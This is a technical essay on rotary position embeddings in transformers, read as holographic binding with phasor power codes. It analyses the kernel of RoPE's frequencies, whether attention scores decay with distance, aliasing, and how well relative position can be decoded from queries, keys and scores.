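| Removing a position | Multiplication by the conjugate | The conjugate inside the dot product | Exact |
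| Similarity | Real part of the inner product, divided by n | The same real part, divided by √d before the softmax | Exact up to scale |
| Exponents | Any real number | Usually whole numbers | Special case |
| Content | Random phasors | Learned numbers of unequal length | Partial |
| Base phases | Usually random, of either sign | Fixed, positive, geometrically spaced | Different |
| Number of elements | Hundreds or thousands | Often 32 or 64 | Different |
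| Storage | Bound pairs added into one vector | One separate key per token | Different |
| Retrieved item | The vector bound to the position | A weighted sum of unrotated values | Different |

The position factor matches FHRR exactly, and the mismatches are in the other parts of the score. The position can be removed exactly even when the content elements have unequal lengths, because this only requires inverting z^m, whose elements all have length one. Removing the content by multiplying q ⊙ z^m by the conjugate of q leaves |q_c|² z_c^m, which has the right angles but uneven lengths. The approximate inverse in Plate's original scheme has the same flaw.

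The kernel theory applies directly when the query and key have the same phase in every component, because all the w_c are then real and nonnegative. The score is then a kernel in Bochner's sense, with the w_c as weights, and cannot exceed its value at offset zero. In the example, the first key matches the query's phases, but the second does not, and its score rises from 2.17 at offset zero to 5.00 at offset two. In general, the score is a sum of shifted cosines, and each shift depends on the two tokens.

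The similarity between the codes for neighbouring positions depends heavily on the frequencies. It is near zero with many random uniform phases, but about 0.97 with RoPE's 32 frequencies and a base of 10,000, because most components hardly turn in one step. Lou and Xu write that the score for constant content approaches a single spike at offset zero as the number of components grows. That would be true of uniform phases, but if more components only divide the frequency range from 1 to 1/10,000 more finely, the similarity of neighbours stays at about 0.97.

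Text uses whole-number positions by convention, but RoPE does not require them. *MAST* (2025), which presents a transformer for teams of agents moving in a plane, applies RoPE to continuous two-dimensional positions.

Attention differs most from a holographic memory in how it stores pairs. Plate's memory sums all its bound pairs into one vector, whereas an attention head keeps each key separate and scores it individually, so the other pairs add no noise to a key's score. The head also doesn't unbind anything to produce its output, because RoPE doesn't rotate the values, so the correspondence applies only to the scores before the softmax.

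It also begins only after the head has formed its queries and keys. Lou and Xu point out that the learned matrices W_q and W_k are not equivalent to complex multiplications. A real 2 × 2 block has four free numbers, and a complex number covers only the two that describe scaling and rotation. The other two describe reflections. To see whether the reflections matter, they trained small four-layer GPT-2-style models and removed the reflections from the query, key and value matrices. This halves the number of parameters in those matrices and makes every step up to the score complex multiplication and addition. At this size, training loss rose slightly, but validation loss on three text datasets differed from that of ordinary RoPE by no more than the noise.

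### Who has drawn the connection

Complex multiplication as a code for word order is older than RoPE. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding word order in complex embeddings*, started from a requirement: moving a word n places should change each element of its vector by a linear operation that depends on n but not on the starting position. Moving by n_1 and then by n_2 must equal moving by n_1 + n_2, so the multiplier for n places is the n-th power of the multiplier for one. Each element therefore has the form

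g(pos) = z_2 · z_1^pos

where |z_1| cannot exceed 1, or the vector would grow without limit. They set |z_1| to exactly 1 because this makes training easier. They describe the result as the element-wise product of a word embedding and a position embedding, which is FHRR binding with a power code in all but name.

Unlike RoPE, the general scheme of Wang and colleagues gives every word its own trained frequencies. Comparing a word of frequency ω at position m with a word of frequency ω′ at position n gives a phase of ωm − ω′n, which doesn't depend only on the offset m − n. Absolute positions cancel in RoPE because all tokens share the same frequencies. Wang and colleagues also applied their code to the input of a network that they had converted to complex numbers throughout, and they reported gains in text classification, translation and language modelling. Su and colleagues list this work among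 methods that "commonly add" position to content, although Wang and colleagues multiply the two.

Su and colleagues derived RoPE from a different requirement, that the dot product of query and key depend on position only through m − n. They work with one pair of coordinates and write each vector as a length and an angle. Setting m = n shows that the product of the two lengths cannot depend on position, and the simplest solution is to keep each length fixed. The angle added at position m must then be the same for every token and grow by equal steps, so it is mθ plus a constant, which they set to zero.

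The score would still depend only on the offset if, instead of keeping a fixed length, each query grew by 1 percent per position and each key shrank by the same factor. Queries and keys would then need different position codes, whereas with phasors the same code works for both.

*Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) arrives at the same product from signal processing, and stresses that earlier analyses of additive sinusoidal position encodings don't fully apply to multiplicative ones.

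From the VSA side, Dhayalkar's (2026) review, *Attention as Binding*, interprets the whole attention mechanism as approximate binding and unbinding. Queries and keys are the roles, values are the fillers, and the attention weights do the unbinding. Dhayalkar instead compares RoPE's rotations to the permutations that VSAs use to mark order, and calls them "differentiable permutation operations". The review doesn't derive this, but for one kind of permutation there is a simple proof that permuting and binding are the same operation.

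Take a vector x with n elements and shift it cyclically by s places, so that y_t = x_(t−s). Its Fourier transform is

F_j(y) = Σ_t x_(t−s) e^(−2πijt/n) = e^(−2πijs/n) F_j(x)

Cyclically shifting a vector by s places therefore multiplies its j-th Fourier element by the s-th power of the phasor e^(−2πij/n), which is binding with a power code in the Fourier domain. For a vector of four elements, a shift by one place adds 0°, −90°, −180° and −270° to the angles of the Fourier elements.

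RoPE generalises this shift but isn't a permutation in any coordinates, because repeating a permutation enough times restores the original order, whereas RoPE's rotations never repeat exactly. Schlegel, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2026) note in *Real-Valued Hyperdimensional Sequence Representations with Hadamard Product Binding and Shift Equivariance* that a random permutation makes a vector at one position nearly orthogonal to the same vector at the next. RoPE changes the vector only a little between neighbouring positions.

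Schlegel and colleagues also come closest to stating the connection. They build position codes from sines and cosines so that fractional power encoding can work with ordinary real multiplication, and they call one of their variants "conceptually related" to RoPE because both encode positions as phases and express shifts as transformations. But they don't say the two are the same, and they note that RoPE puts position into attention, whereas they bind explicit position vectors into a representation of the sequence. *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations* rebuilds attention with Plate's operations, but its aim is to process malware files of 100,000 or more tokens efficiently. Few publications, if any, state explicitly that RoPE is FHRR binding with a fractional power code.

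### How general the rotary form is

For one-dimensional positions, binding with phasor powers is close to being the only option. Van de Geijn and colleagues consider encodings that rotate the whole d-coordinate vector by the matrix exp(Ap), where p is the position and A can be any skew-symmetric matrix (one whose transpose equals −A). They prove that RoPE with learned frequencies can reproduce every such encoding.

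The proof changes coordinates by factoring the skew-symmetric matrix as A = UΛU*, where U is unitary, U* is its conjugate transpose and Λ is diagonal with purely imaginary entries. Then exp(Ap) = U exp(Λp) U*, and exp(Λp) multiplies each element by a phasor raised to the power p. The score contains U* only next to W_q and W_k, so these learned matrices can absorb it. The result covers rotations and lets their frequencies vary, whereas standard RoPE fixes them.

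Such a result implies little about training, because coordinates that are equivalent on paper can still train very differently. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a later variant, mixes groups of four coordinates with a fixed matrix before and after rotating them. In models of 650 million and 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the average over five benchmarks by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Since the learned matrices could absorb the mixing, the gain can't come from a richer set of possible attention scores. It must come from how training proceeds or from the frequencies used. With a random mixing matrix, the average was only about 35, compared with 51 without mixing.

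Van de Geijn and colleagues also doubt that the cancellation of absolute positions explains RoPE's success. They designed a version for images, Spherical RoPE, whose horizontal and vertical rotations do not commute, so absolute positions no longer cancel. It learned at least as well as the versions with exact cancellation. Another version, which kept the cancellation but used a single rotation frequency, did better than standard learned position vectors but worse than the other rotary methods. These results suggest that a range of frequencies matters more than exact dependence on the offset, though both come from vision models and text may differ.

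### What the binding account adds to rotation matrices

None of the algebra so far requires FHRR. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) describes RoPE with a block-diagonal matrix R that rotates each pair by its own frequency. Position m corresponds to the matrix power R^m, and because the transpose of a rotation is its inverse,

(R^m q) · (R^n k) = q · R^(n−m) k

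This one-line formula gives the same score without phasors or binding. The objection is correct as far as the formula goes, since we learn nothing new about a trained model by renaming a rotation.

FHRR comes with a body of results about codes of this form, though some are not unique to it. The kernel theory belongs equally to random Fourier features, and *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations* (2024) notes that the two encodings coincide. Anyone who starts from rotation matrices could therefore take the kernel theory from random Fourier features.

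The decoder is more specific to VSAs. To find the position in q ⊙ z^m when q is known, one multiplies by the conjugate of q, compares the result with z^0, z^1, z^2 and so on, and picks the best match. Rotation matrices can express each of these steps, but the VSA literature also includes estimates of how often this search picks the wrong position. For random phases, the error probability can be calculated from the spread of chance similarities and the number of candidate positions. RoPE's frequencies are few and not random, so the estimate must be recalculated with the actual θ_c and lengths of the query's components. It then gives a checkable prediction of how accurately a given query or score determines a position, which makes the binding account testable.

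## Whether the score falls with distance

Su and colleagues, who introduced RoPE, listed "long-term decay" among its properties, meaning that the inner product of query and key shrinks as the distance between the two tokens grows. They considered this desirable because distant words usually have less to do with each other. Later work often takes the claim as given. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which tokens a model should attend to in long texts, assumes on this basis that attention weights shrink at least exponentially with distance, except on the first few tokens.

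In S = Re Σ_c w_c e^(irθ_c), the offset r only rotates unit phasors, so whether the sum gets smaller as r grows depends on the content products w_c.

### The kernel of RoPE's frequencies

The easiest case is a query and a key with identical, constant content, so that every w_c has the same positive value. Set that value to 1 and write N = d/2 for the number of components. The score divided by N is then the kernel of RoPE's frequencies:

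K(r) = (1/N) Σ_c cos(r b^(−(c−1)/N))

With many components, the average becomes an integral over x = (c − 1)/N from 0 to 1. Substituting θ = b^(−x), for which dx = −dθ/(θ ln b), gives

K(r) ≈ (1/ln b) ∫ cos(rθ)/θ dθ = [Ci(r) − Ci(r/b)] / ln b

where the integral runs from 1/b to 1 and Ci is a standard function, the cosine integral. Liu and colleagues arrive at the same integral, but the last step of their formula omits the division by ln b, without which the kernel would be about 9 at an offset of one token.

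Ci(x) is close to zero for large x and close to ln x + 0.577 for small x. For offsets well above 1 and well below b, this leaves

K(r) ≈ 1 − (ln r + 0.577)/ln b

Components that have turned by much less than a radian contribute nearly 1 each, while those that have turned many times mostly cancel one another. K(r) is therefore roughly the fraction of components that have barely turned. Because the frequencies are evenly spaced on a log scale, each tenfold increase in distance reduces this fraction by the same amount, 0.25 for b = 10,000.

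The table compares the integral with direct sums over 64 and 32 components. These are fresh calculations from the two formulas, not published figures.

| Offset r | Integral | 64 components | 32 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.05 |

The sums differ from the integral at long distances because the fast components no longer sample the cosine finely enough. At an offset of 1,000, the two fastest of 64 components have turned by 1,000 and 866 radians, so the cosine of one can't be predicted from the cosine of the other. About 26 of the 64 components are too widely spaced in this way. If their cosines behaved like random numbers, they would shift the average by around 0.06 in either direction.

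Su and colleagues are right that the score falls with distance when content is constant, though it falls slowly and not perfectly smoothly. The softmax turns this decline into a power law. If the scaled score is A at offset zero and A·K(r) at offset r, the attention weight is proportional to r^(−A/ln b) over the middle range of distances. With A = 9.2, the weight falls as 1/r. An exponential eventually falls much faster than a power law, so the kernel alone doesn't justify the exponential bound in *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference*.

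### RoFormer's proof

Su and colleagues argue for decay with an upper bound that applies to any content. Let P_c be the sum of the first c phasors, e^(irθ_1) + … + e^(irθ_c). Each phasor is the difference between two successive partial sums. Regrouping the score accordingly, a step known as Abel summation, gives

|Σ_c w_c e^(irθ_c)| ≤ max_c |w_(c+1) − w_c| · Σ_c |P_c|

with w_(N+1) set to zero. They then plot the average of |P_c| against distance and find that it declines, from roughly 20 to roughly 8 over some 250 tokens.

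An upper bound on the score can fall with distance even if the score does not, and this bound is very loose. When every w_c equals 1, the largest difference between neighbours is also 1, because the last component is followed by zero. The bound is then N times the average of |P_c|, or between about 8N and 20N over the plotted range. But the score is then a sum of N cosines, which can never exceed N. The bound therefore doesn't restrict the score even for constant content, where the score does fall with distance.

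*CoCA* (2023) modifies attention so that each key component points in the same direction as the matching query component, and it has a tighter bound. The bound replaces |P_c| with the absolute value of a sum of cosines, which is never larger, and the complex products with their lengths, which differ by no more than the products do. The argument requires every w_c to be real and nonnegative.

### When the content varies

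If every w_c is real and nonnegative, the score peaks at offset zero, like any kernel. How quickly it falls depends on how the weight is distributed across components. With all the weight on the slowest of 64 components, the score at 1,000 tokens is still 99 percent of its maximum. With all of it on the fastest, the score is proportional to cos r and oscillates without declining. Even when the content matches, the score falls gradually only if the weight is spread over many frequencies. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) argues that training determines this spread, because a model learns to rely on the frequencies that suit the distances over which its data contain useful dependencies.

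Other phases produce other curves. If every w_c is −1, a head with 64 components has a score of −64 at offset zero and about −10 at 1,000 tokens, so the score rises with distance. If every query component is a quarter turn behind its key component, the cosines become sines and the average score per component follows

[Si(r) − Si(r/b)] / ln b

where Si is the sine integral. This curve starts at zero and then hardly changes, with values of about 0.18, 0.17 and 0.16 at offsets of 10, 100 and 1,000. Over the same range the cosine version drops from 0.68 to 0.19. Liu and colleagues restore the discarded imaginary part by adding attention heads with exactly this quarter turn. In their models with 1.5 billion parameters, the extra heads raised the average on one long-context benchmark, RULER, from 35.1 to 37.5, but lowered it on another, BABILong, from 29.5 to 22.9. A flatter curve isn't obviously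 better.

If the query and key are random and independent of each other, the mean of w_c is the mean of q_c times the conjugate of the mean of k_c. If the query or the key has zero mean in every component, the average score is zero at every offset, so it cannot decay with distance.

Barbero and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, prove that the mean score is the same at every offset when the coordinates of the queries and keys are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Rotating such a key leaves its distribution unchanged, so the spread of the scores is also the same at every offset.

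They also found that, in a synthetic comparison, scores fell with distance when the queries and keys consisted entirely of ones, but not when their coordinates were normally distributed. They object that the usual argument for decay starts with vectors that already point the same way, whereas the dot product of misaligned vectors can increase with distance. They prove that for any query and any offset, there is a key that makes the score peak at that offset.

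The binding account gives the same answer from the formula alone. It predicts that the score declines with distance for pairs whose content matches component by component, with no general decline for other pairs. RoPE's frequencies only determine how fast the score declines for the matching pairs.

This makes the kernel a measure of how well a head can pick out a match. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) compares the average score of a key similar to the query with that of a random key. Suppose all coordinates have mean μ and variance σ², and the similar key is the query plus a little independent noise. The averages are

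similar key: 2(μ² + σ²) N K(r)

random key: 2μ² N K(r)

The similar key's advantage is therefore 2σ² N K(r), which falls with distance and is negative wherever K is. According to the integral formula, it first becomes negative at a distance of about 0.62b, or about 6,200 tokens for a base b of 10,000. Beyond that point, a random key would on average score higher than a similar one.

In practice the advantage becomes too small well before that. With 64 components, μ = 0 and σ = 1, a similar key scores 128 on average at offset zero, 61 at 100 tokens and 20 at 1,000. Random keys score zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 11, and the best of 1,000 random keys typically reaches about 37. A similar key 100 tokens away would therefore usually score higher than all of them, but one 1,000 tokens away would usually score lower than at least one. Chance similarities limit how weak a match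 a clean-up memory can recognise in the same way. A trained head can do better by keeping the matching content in its slow components.

### Scores in trained models

Assuming that content has a mean of zero is as artificial as assuming a vector of ones. If queries and keys have nonzero means, even unrelated tokens have a nonzero average content product, so by the formula for random keys above, their average score also follows K(r). *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case, assuming that the average content product is the same in every component. If its real part is positive, near tokens score higher than far ones on average, provided that the base and the number of components are large enough; if it is negative, far tokens score higher. Raising the base reduces the difference in average score between any two given distances.

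They also measured the gap in a model with the LLaMA 3 architecture. They sampled 10,000 pairs of scores, one from tokens at most 100 positions apart and the other from tokens 10,000 to 10,100 positions apart. The near score was higher by 4.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.85. A difference of 4.1 before the softmax makes the nearer token's weight about 60 times larger.

That is strong evidence that decay occurs in a real model, beyond pairs with obviously matching content, but weaker evidence about the cause. Text is mostly local, so a model may learn to favour nearby tokens whatever its position encoding. Pretraining used contexts of 8,192 tokens, so part of the gap could also come from distances longer than any in pretraining. However, the gap averaged 0.03 in a second model, which used the encoding that Wang and colleagues propose. In that encoding, the content of the two tokens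 determines how quickly the score oscillates with distance. The two models predicted text about equally well up to 16,384 tokens, so good predictions do not seem to require a large average gap.

The measurement is compatible with Barbero's Gaussian result, which assumes zero means. But it implies that "matched content" must include an average match shared by most pairs of tokens. Such a match could come from a constant vector that a head adds to all its queries and keys.

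Attention weights vary less regularly with distance than scores do. *HoPE* (2024) examined attention in models with RoPE and with two other encodings, and found no steady decline over the whole text. The weights fell with distance among neighbouring tokens but rose again for the first tokens in the text, making a U shape. Learned absolute positions produced the same shape, so RoPE's frequencies can't fully explain it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* finds that RoPE's slowly rotating components induce decay within a layer, but that the causal mask's growing bias toward earlier tokens works against this decay.

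According to ICLR Blogposts' *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?*, decay also fails when the text is longer than anything in training, possibly because many query and key components are at obtuse angles to each other. In the binding formula, an obtuse angle gives w_c a negative real part, so that component contributes a negative amount at offset zero and has more room to rise than to fall.

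### Choosing the frequencies

If the frequencies determine the kernel, one can try to design it. *RFF-RoPE* treats RoPE as a case of random Fourier features and draws each frequency from a distribution that is symmetric around zero. For a fixed query and key, positive and negative frequencies are then equally likely, so the sine terms cancel on average over the draws:

E[S(r)] = (q · k) K(r)

By Bochner's theorem, K can be any valid kernel. Standard RoPE separates content and position less cleanly because its frequencies are all positive and the sine terms remain.

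The proposal comes without experiments, and it may not change much. A model draws its frequencies only once, so its scores differ from the average over many draws. With 64 equally weighted components, the typical sampling error far from the peak is about 9 percent of the maximum score. The kernel also multiplies q · k, which averages zero over token pairs in an untrained head with random weights, so the kernel doesn't affect the average score until training makes some queries and keys match. After that, training can also change the phases and weights of the components.

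In *nD-RoPE*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report measured gains for positions in two or more dimensions. They represent content as a function in space and position as a shift of that function. A Fourier transform turns the shift into phasors, and keeping finitely many frequencies leaves an element-wise product of content and phasors, which is binding. Random frequencies tie the encoding to the scale of one chosen kernel, so they arrange the frequencies by design. In two dimensions, each scale has three frequency vectors 120° apart. In three dimensions, each scale has four, pointing to the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

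They compared this with rotating separately along each axis and with frequencies learned in training. The table shows percentages, and higher is better. The image and video models were all trained on pictures 224 pixels wide.

| Test | Separate axes | Learned frequencies | nD-RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 224 pixels | 80.89 | 80.90 | 81.07 |
| Images, 512 pixels | 76.10 | 79.11 | 79.46 |
| Images, 1,024 pixels | 20.64 | 16.63 | 35.51 |
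| Images rotated by 30° | 70.61 | 71.34 | 78.51 |
| Video, 224 pixels | 73.23 | 73.12 | 75.85 |
| 3D objects, dot-product attention | 80.98 | 81.40 | 85.07 |
| Street scenes in 3D, dot-product attention | 70.25 | 68.40 | 67.12 |

The difference is negligible on ordinary images but substantial on rotated ones, where one would expect a kernel without preferred directions to help. At 1,024 pixels, nD-RoPE beats the other rotary versions, but ordinary learned positions reach 50.99. On the street scenes, nD-RoPE is the worst of the three with dot-product attention and leads only with a different attention mechanism. In one dimension the design reduces to standard RoPE, so the results don't show whether a different kernel would help with text.

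Agarwal, Wang and Richard (2025), in *Of All StrIPEs*, compare RoPE with an encoding based on random Fourier features for music. The random-feature encoding multiplies content by cosines only. RoPE also has the term sin(rθ_c)(q_1 k_2 − q_2 k_1), where subscripts 1 and 2 denote the two coordinates of a component. This term changes sign when the query and key contents are swapped, so RoPE, unlike a cosine kernel, can distinguish "A before B" from "B before A". They also combined RoPE's rotations with the random-feature method's step of summing the components before computing attention. The combination performed best at harmonising melodies when the positions carried labels for musical structure instead of plain time steps. Performance also rose with the amount of information those labels gave about the notes, so much of the gain probably came from the choice of positions rather than the shape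 of the kernel.

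## Recovering relative position from queries, keys and scores

The score formula computes a number from content and an offset. Recovering the offset from the vectors or the score is harder, and whether it works depends on what one already knows about the content.

### When the content is known

Suppose one has the rotated query q ⊙ z^m and the rotated key k ⊙ z^n, and also knows q and k. Multiplying the rotated query by the conjugate of the rotated key gives, in each component,

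u_c = w_c e^(irθ_c)

Dividing by w_c, wherever it isn't zero, leaves e^(irθ_c). All the components together form z^r, the code for the offset.

To turn this code into a number, one compares it with the code for every candidate offset s:

C(s) = Re Σ_c e^(irθ_c) e^(−isθ_c) = Σ_c cos((r − s)θ_c)

At s = r, every cosine is 1. At any other whole-number s, the fastest component's cosine is below 1, because its rotation never repeats exactly. Without noise, the best match is therefore always r. With 32 components and 1,000 candidates, the search computes 32,000 cosines, which takes a computer very little time.

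Fractional power codes can also represent non-integers such as 7.38, so a decoder can't try every possible value. Frady and colleagues therefore decode in two steps. They first compare the vector with stored anchor codes (z^1.6, z^3.2, z^4.8 and so on) and take the most similar one. They then adjust s from that anchor's value in whichever direction increases C(s), until C(s) stops rising.

The spacing of 1.6 comes from the sinc kernel, whose central peak extends one unit to either side. Every value within the row lies within 0.8 of some anchor and has a similarity of at least 0.23 to it, while anchors more than one unit away have a similarity of at most 0.13. If the anchors were 2 apart, a value halfway between two of them would have zero similarity to every anchor. Frady and colleagues call the second step convex optimisation. Strictly, the sinc function is not concave beyond about 0.66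 from its peak, but it rises steadily toward the peak from anywhere within one unit, which is enough for hill climbing.

Offsets in text are whole numbers, so a decoder for RoPE can skip the second step and try them all.

### Aliasing between frequencies

A single component does not reliably indicate distance. The fastest one, at θ = 1, is only 0.018 radians past its starting angle after 44 tokens, so its cosine is 0.9998, nearly the same as at offset 0. A slower component with θ = 0.01 has a cosine of 0.905 at offset 44, which is enough to distinguish the two offsets.

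*EchoingPixels* (2025), which reduces the number of tokens in models for audio and video, shows the same problem by estimating distance from each component separately. It divides the component's angle, counted from 0 to 2π, by its frequency. For an offset of 44, the fast component (θ = 1) gives an estimate of 0.018 tokens and the slow one (θ = 0.01) gives 44. But if each angle is off by up to 0.1 radians, the slow estimate is off by up to 10 tokens and the fast one by only 0.1, apart from the unknown number of full turns. Together, the two components recover the offset, because the slow one narrows it to between 34 and 54, and only 44 in that range fits the fast one's angle.

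Two fast components are little better than one for telling offsets apart if they return to their starting angles together. In a 64-coordinate head with a base of 10,000, each frequency is 0.7499 times the one before, very nearly three quarters. At an offset of 25 tokens, the fastest component has made almost four turns and the next almost three. At 402 tokens, the four fastest have made almost exactly 64, 48, 36 and 27 turns, and all four cosines are above 0.99. The fifth has made 20.2 turns and has a cosine of 0.11, so it is the fastest component that clearly distinguishes this offset from zero.

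Aliasing also occurs in trained models. *WavePrune* (2026) examines attention maps of the language model Qwen3-8B, in which a line parallel to the diagonal means that tokens attend to others at one fixed offset. Several of these lines disappear when each component acts only within its first full turn, which for θ = 1 means the first six tokens. At least some of the lines are apparently aliases of a shorter offset, although other researchers had often interpreted such lines as useful structure for long texts.

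### How much noise the decoder tolerates

Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the real and imaginary parts of every element of z^r. The decoder makes a mistake when some wrong offset r + d scores higher than r. The average lead of the right answer is

G(d) = Σ_c (1 − cos dθ_c) = N(1 − K(d))

and the noise in that lead has standard deviation σ√(2G(d)). The probability that r + d wins is therefore Φ(−√(G(d)/2)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

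With RoPE's 32 components, G(1) is 1.08 and G(2) is 3.70, so nearly all mistakes are off by one token. The fastest component contributes 0.46 of the 1.08, and the three fastest contribute 0.88. The table gives the noise level, calculated from this formula for candidate offsets up to 300, at which the decoder picks a wrong offset about 1 percent of the time.

| Components used | Tolerable noise σ |
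|---|---|
| θ = 1 only | 0.003 |
| θ = 1 and 0.01 | 0.045 |
| θ = 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.11 |
| Every fourth component, 8 in all | 0.20 |
| All 32 components | 0.29 |
| 32 random uniform phases | about 1 |

Eight well-spread components give most of the accuracy of 32 when recovering relative position, and two are enough if the noise is below about 5 percent of a phasor's length. Random phases allow more accurate recovery than RoPE's frequencies because they make neighbouring positions as dissimilar as distant ones. RoPE trades some of that precision for codes that change gradually with position, though its errors are small.

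These figures assume that all components are equally strong. If noise affects u before the division by w, each term of G(d) has weight |w_c|², so the exact offset is hard to recover from a head that keeps its content in slow components. With a single component of length one at θ = 0.01, the tolerable noise is only 0.002. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) uses the term "positional insensitivity" for the corresponding problem in scores, where moving a token by one place changes the score too little to tell the two places apart.

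Raising the base makes more of the components slow. *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a larger base helps a model tell tokens apart but always removes some of its ability to tell positions apart. The decoder also gets worse at telling positions apart, but only mildly. Raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 lowers G(1) from 1.08 to 0.84 and the tolerable noise from 0.29 to 0.25. The paper's conclusion is about scores, though, where a model can't inspect the components one by one.

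### When the content is unknown

Without q and k, the rotated vectors alone don't determine the offset. Take any number a, multiply each w_c by e^(iaθ_c), and replace r by r − a:

w_c e^(iaθ_c) · e^(i(r−a)θ_c) = w_c e^(irθ_c)

A rotated query q ⊙ z^m can also be written as (q ⊙ z^a) ⊙ z^(m−a) for any number a, so the vector alone doesn't determine whether the query is q at position m or q ⊙ z^a at position m − a. Each rotated key has the same ambiguity. Both explanations give identical components, so anything computed from the components, including the score, is also identical.

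For example, if two components have frequencies 1 and 0.01, a content product with both phases at zero and an offset of 5 gives angles of 5 and 0.05 radians. A content product with phases of 3 and 0.03 radians and an offset of 2 gives the same angles. Longer vectors don't remove the ambiguity, because every added component has it too.

A head can use this ambiguity to choose where its score peaks. Barbero and colleagues give the construction as Proposition 3.1 of *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*. For any nonzero query q and any offset r, set the key to k = q ⊙ z^r. The content product is then |q_c|² e^(−irθ_c), and the score at an offset s is

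S(s) = Σ_c |q_c|² cos((s − r)θ_c)

The score is largest at s = r because the content has the same effect as a displacement of r tokens, which the real displacement cancels. The proposition guarantees this maximum, but scores at other displacements can be almost as high. For example, a query whose only nonzero component has θ = 1 satisfies the proposition, yet its score 44 tokens further on is 99.98 percent of the maximum.

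A second ambiguity concerns the head's learned matrices. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for changes of coordinates that preserve a model's output, rotating each component by its own fixed angle, the same for all queries and keys, leaves every score unchanged. A 64-coordinate head has 32 such angles. The phase of a single query therefore has meaning only in the coordinates that training happened to produce.

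Any way out has to come from knowing which contents are likely. If p is the probability density of the content products, Bayes' rule gives

P(r | u) ∝ P(r) · p(u ⊙ z^(−r))

If all phases are equally likely and independent, p has the same value for every r, so the vectors give no information about r. This holds for the zero-mean Gaussian queries and keys of Barbero and colleagues. If the phases cluster around particular values, the vectors are informative because a wrong r produces an implausible content product.

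VSA researchers call this the factoring problem. Kleyko and colleagues point out that unbinding takes a single step when one factor is known, but requires a search over combinations when neither is. With 100 candidates for each factor, there are 10,000 pairs. Their method, the resonator network, avoids trying every pair by guessing one factor, unbinding it to estimate the other, cleaning up that estimate against the list of candidates, and repeating. In their tests on factoring integers, the vector length needed for 95 percent accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the number of candidates. They also scaled their codes so that neighbouring candidates had almost no similarity. Attention heads use short vectors, and their neighbouring positions have a similarity of 0.97, so the method would probably do badly on them. No method can separate two candidate contents that differ exactly by a power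 of z.

### Typical content in trained models

In trained models, content is often far from random. *TriAttention* (2026) finds that the unrotated queries and keys of most heads cluster tightly around a fixed vector. Its measure is the length of the average vector divided by the average length, which is 1 if all the vectors are the same and near 0 if they point in all directions. In Qwen3-8B, this ratio averaged about 0.98 on mathematics, code and chat alike, and about 90 percent of heads were above 0.95.

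One could then decode positions with the average query and key instead of the true ones. If the lengths are equal, a value of 0.98 corresponds to phases that scatter by about 0.2 radians. The query and the key both contribute, so the phase of w_c scatters by about 0.28 radians, which is close to the decoder's limit for 1 percent errors. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that all 32 components are equally concentrated and vary independently. But *TriAttention* selects the components that contribute most to the score, which may not include the fast ones that separate neighbouring tokens.

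Nobody seems to have published how accurately relative position can be decoded from queries, keys and scores. *TriAttention* tests the reverse, predicting scores from distance. For each head, it averages the unrotated queries and keys over a calibration set and puts these averages into the score formula to get a curve of score against distance. It then compares each curve with the actual scores at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in a text of about 10,000 tokens. The correlation was 0.72 for the first head of the first layer in Qwen3-8B, and the mean across all heads was above 0.5 in each of three model families.

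A correlation of 0.72 means that distance and average content explain about half of the variation in a query's scores at those distances, which is a lot for a prediction that ignores what the two tokens are. *TriAttention* uses the curves to decide which stored keys a model can discard. With limited memory, Qwen3-8B solved 32.9 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 17.5 percent using an earlier method with the same memory and 40.8 percent with all keys kept. But a curve that predicts scores well may not be invertible, because it can reach the same height at several distances.

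*LLM Biases* (2026) faces the same problem when it tries to isolate the effect of position on attention, because the score mixes distance with the lengths and phases of the content. The paper therefore holds the content fixed by comparing two tokens with identical keys at different distances.

### What scores reveal

A score adds all the components into one real number, so it carries even less information than the vectors. The second key in the earlier two-component example scores 4.08 at offsets of both 1 and 3, so one can't determine the offset from that score even when both contents are known exactly. If the contents are unknown, a score of 2.17 could come from the first key at an offset of 2 or from the second at an offset of 0.

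If several keys have the same content and known spacing, their scores trace out part of the curve S(r), perhaps including its peak. But the scores still don't determine the peak's offset, because shifting the curve by *a* tokens is the same as changing the content by *z^a*.

The head doesn't have to solve this problem, because it only needs to give the most weight to the right token, and the softmax does that by comparing scores. Choosing an offset sharply takes several frequencies as well as large scores. Suppose all keys have the same content and the eight fastest components each contribute up to 5 to the scaled score, for a total of 40, with all their peaks at an offset of 1. In a text of a few hundred tokens, the preceding token then receives about 99 percent of the weight, and the tokens on either side of it about half a percent each. If the fastest component contributed all 40, the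 token at offset 45 would receive more than 99 percent as much weight as the one at offset 1.

*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice for models with limited precision. A head selects a single token when that token's score exceeds all others by enough that the other weights round to zero. With standard RoPE, a head can look back a fixed number of steps only while the target token keeps that lead, and longer texts contain more offsets at which the components nearly realign.

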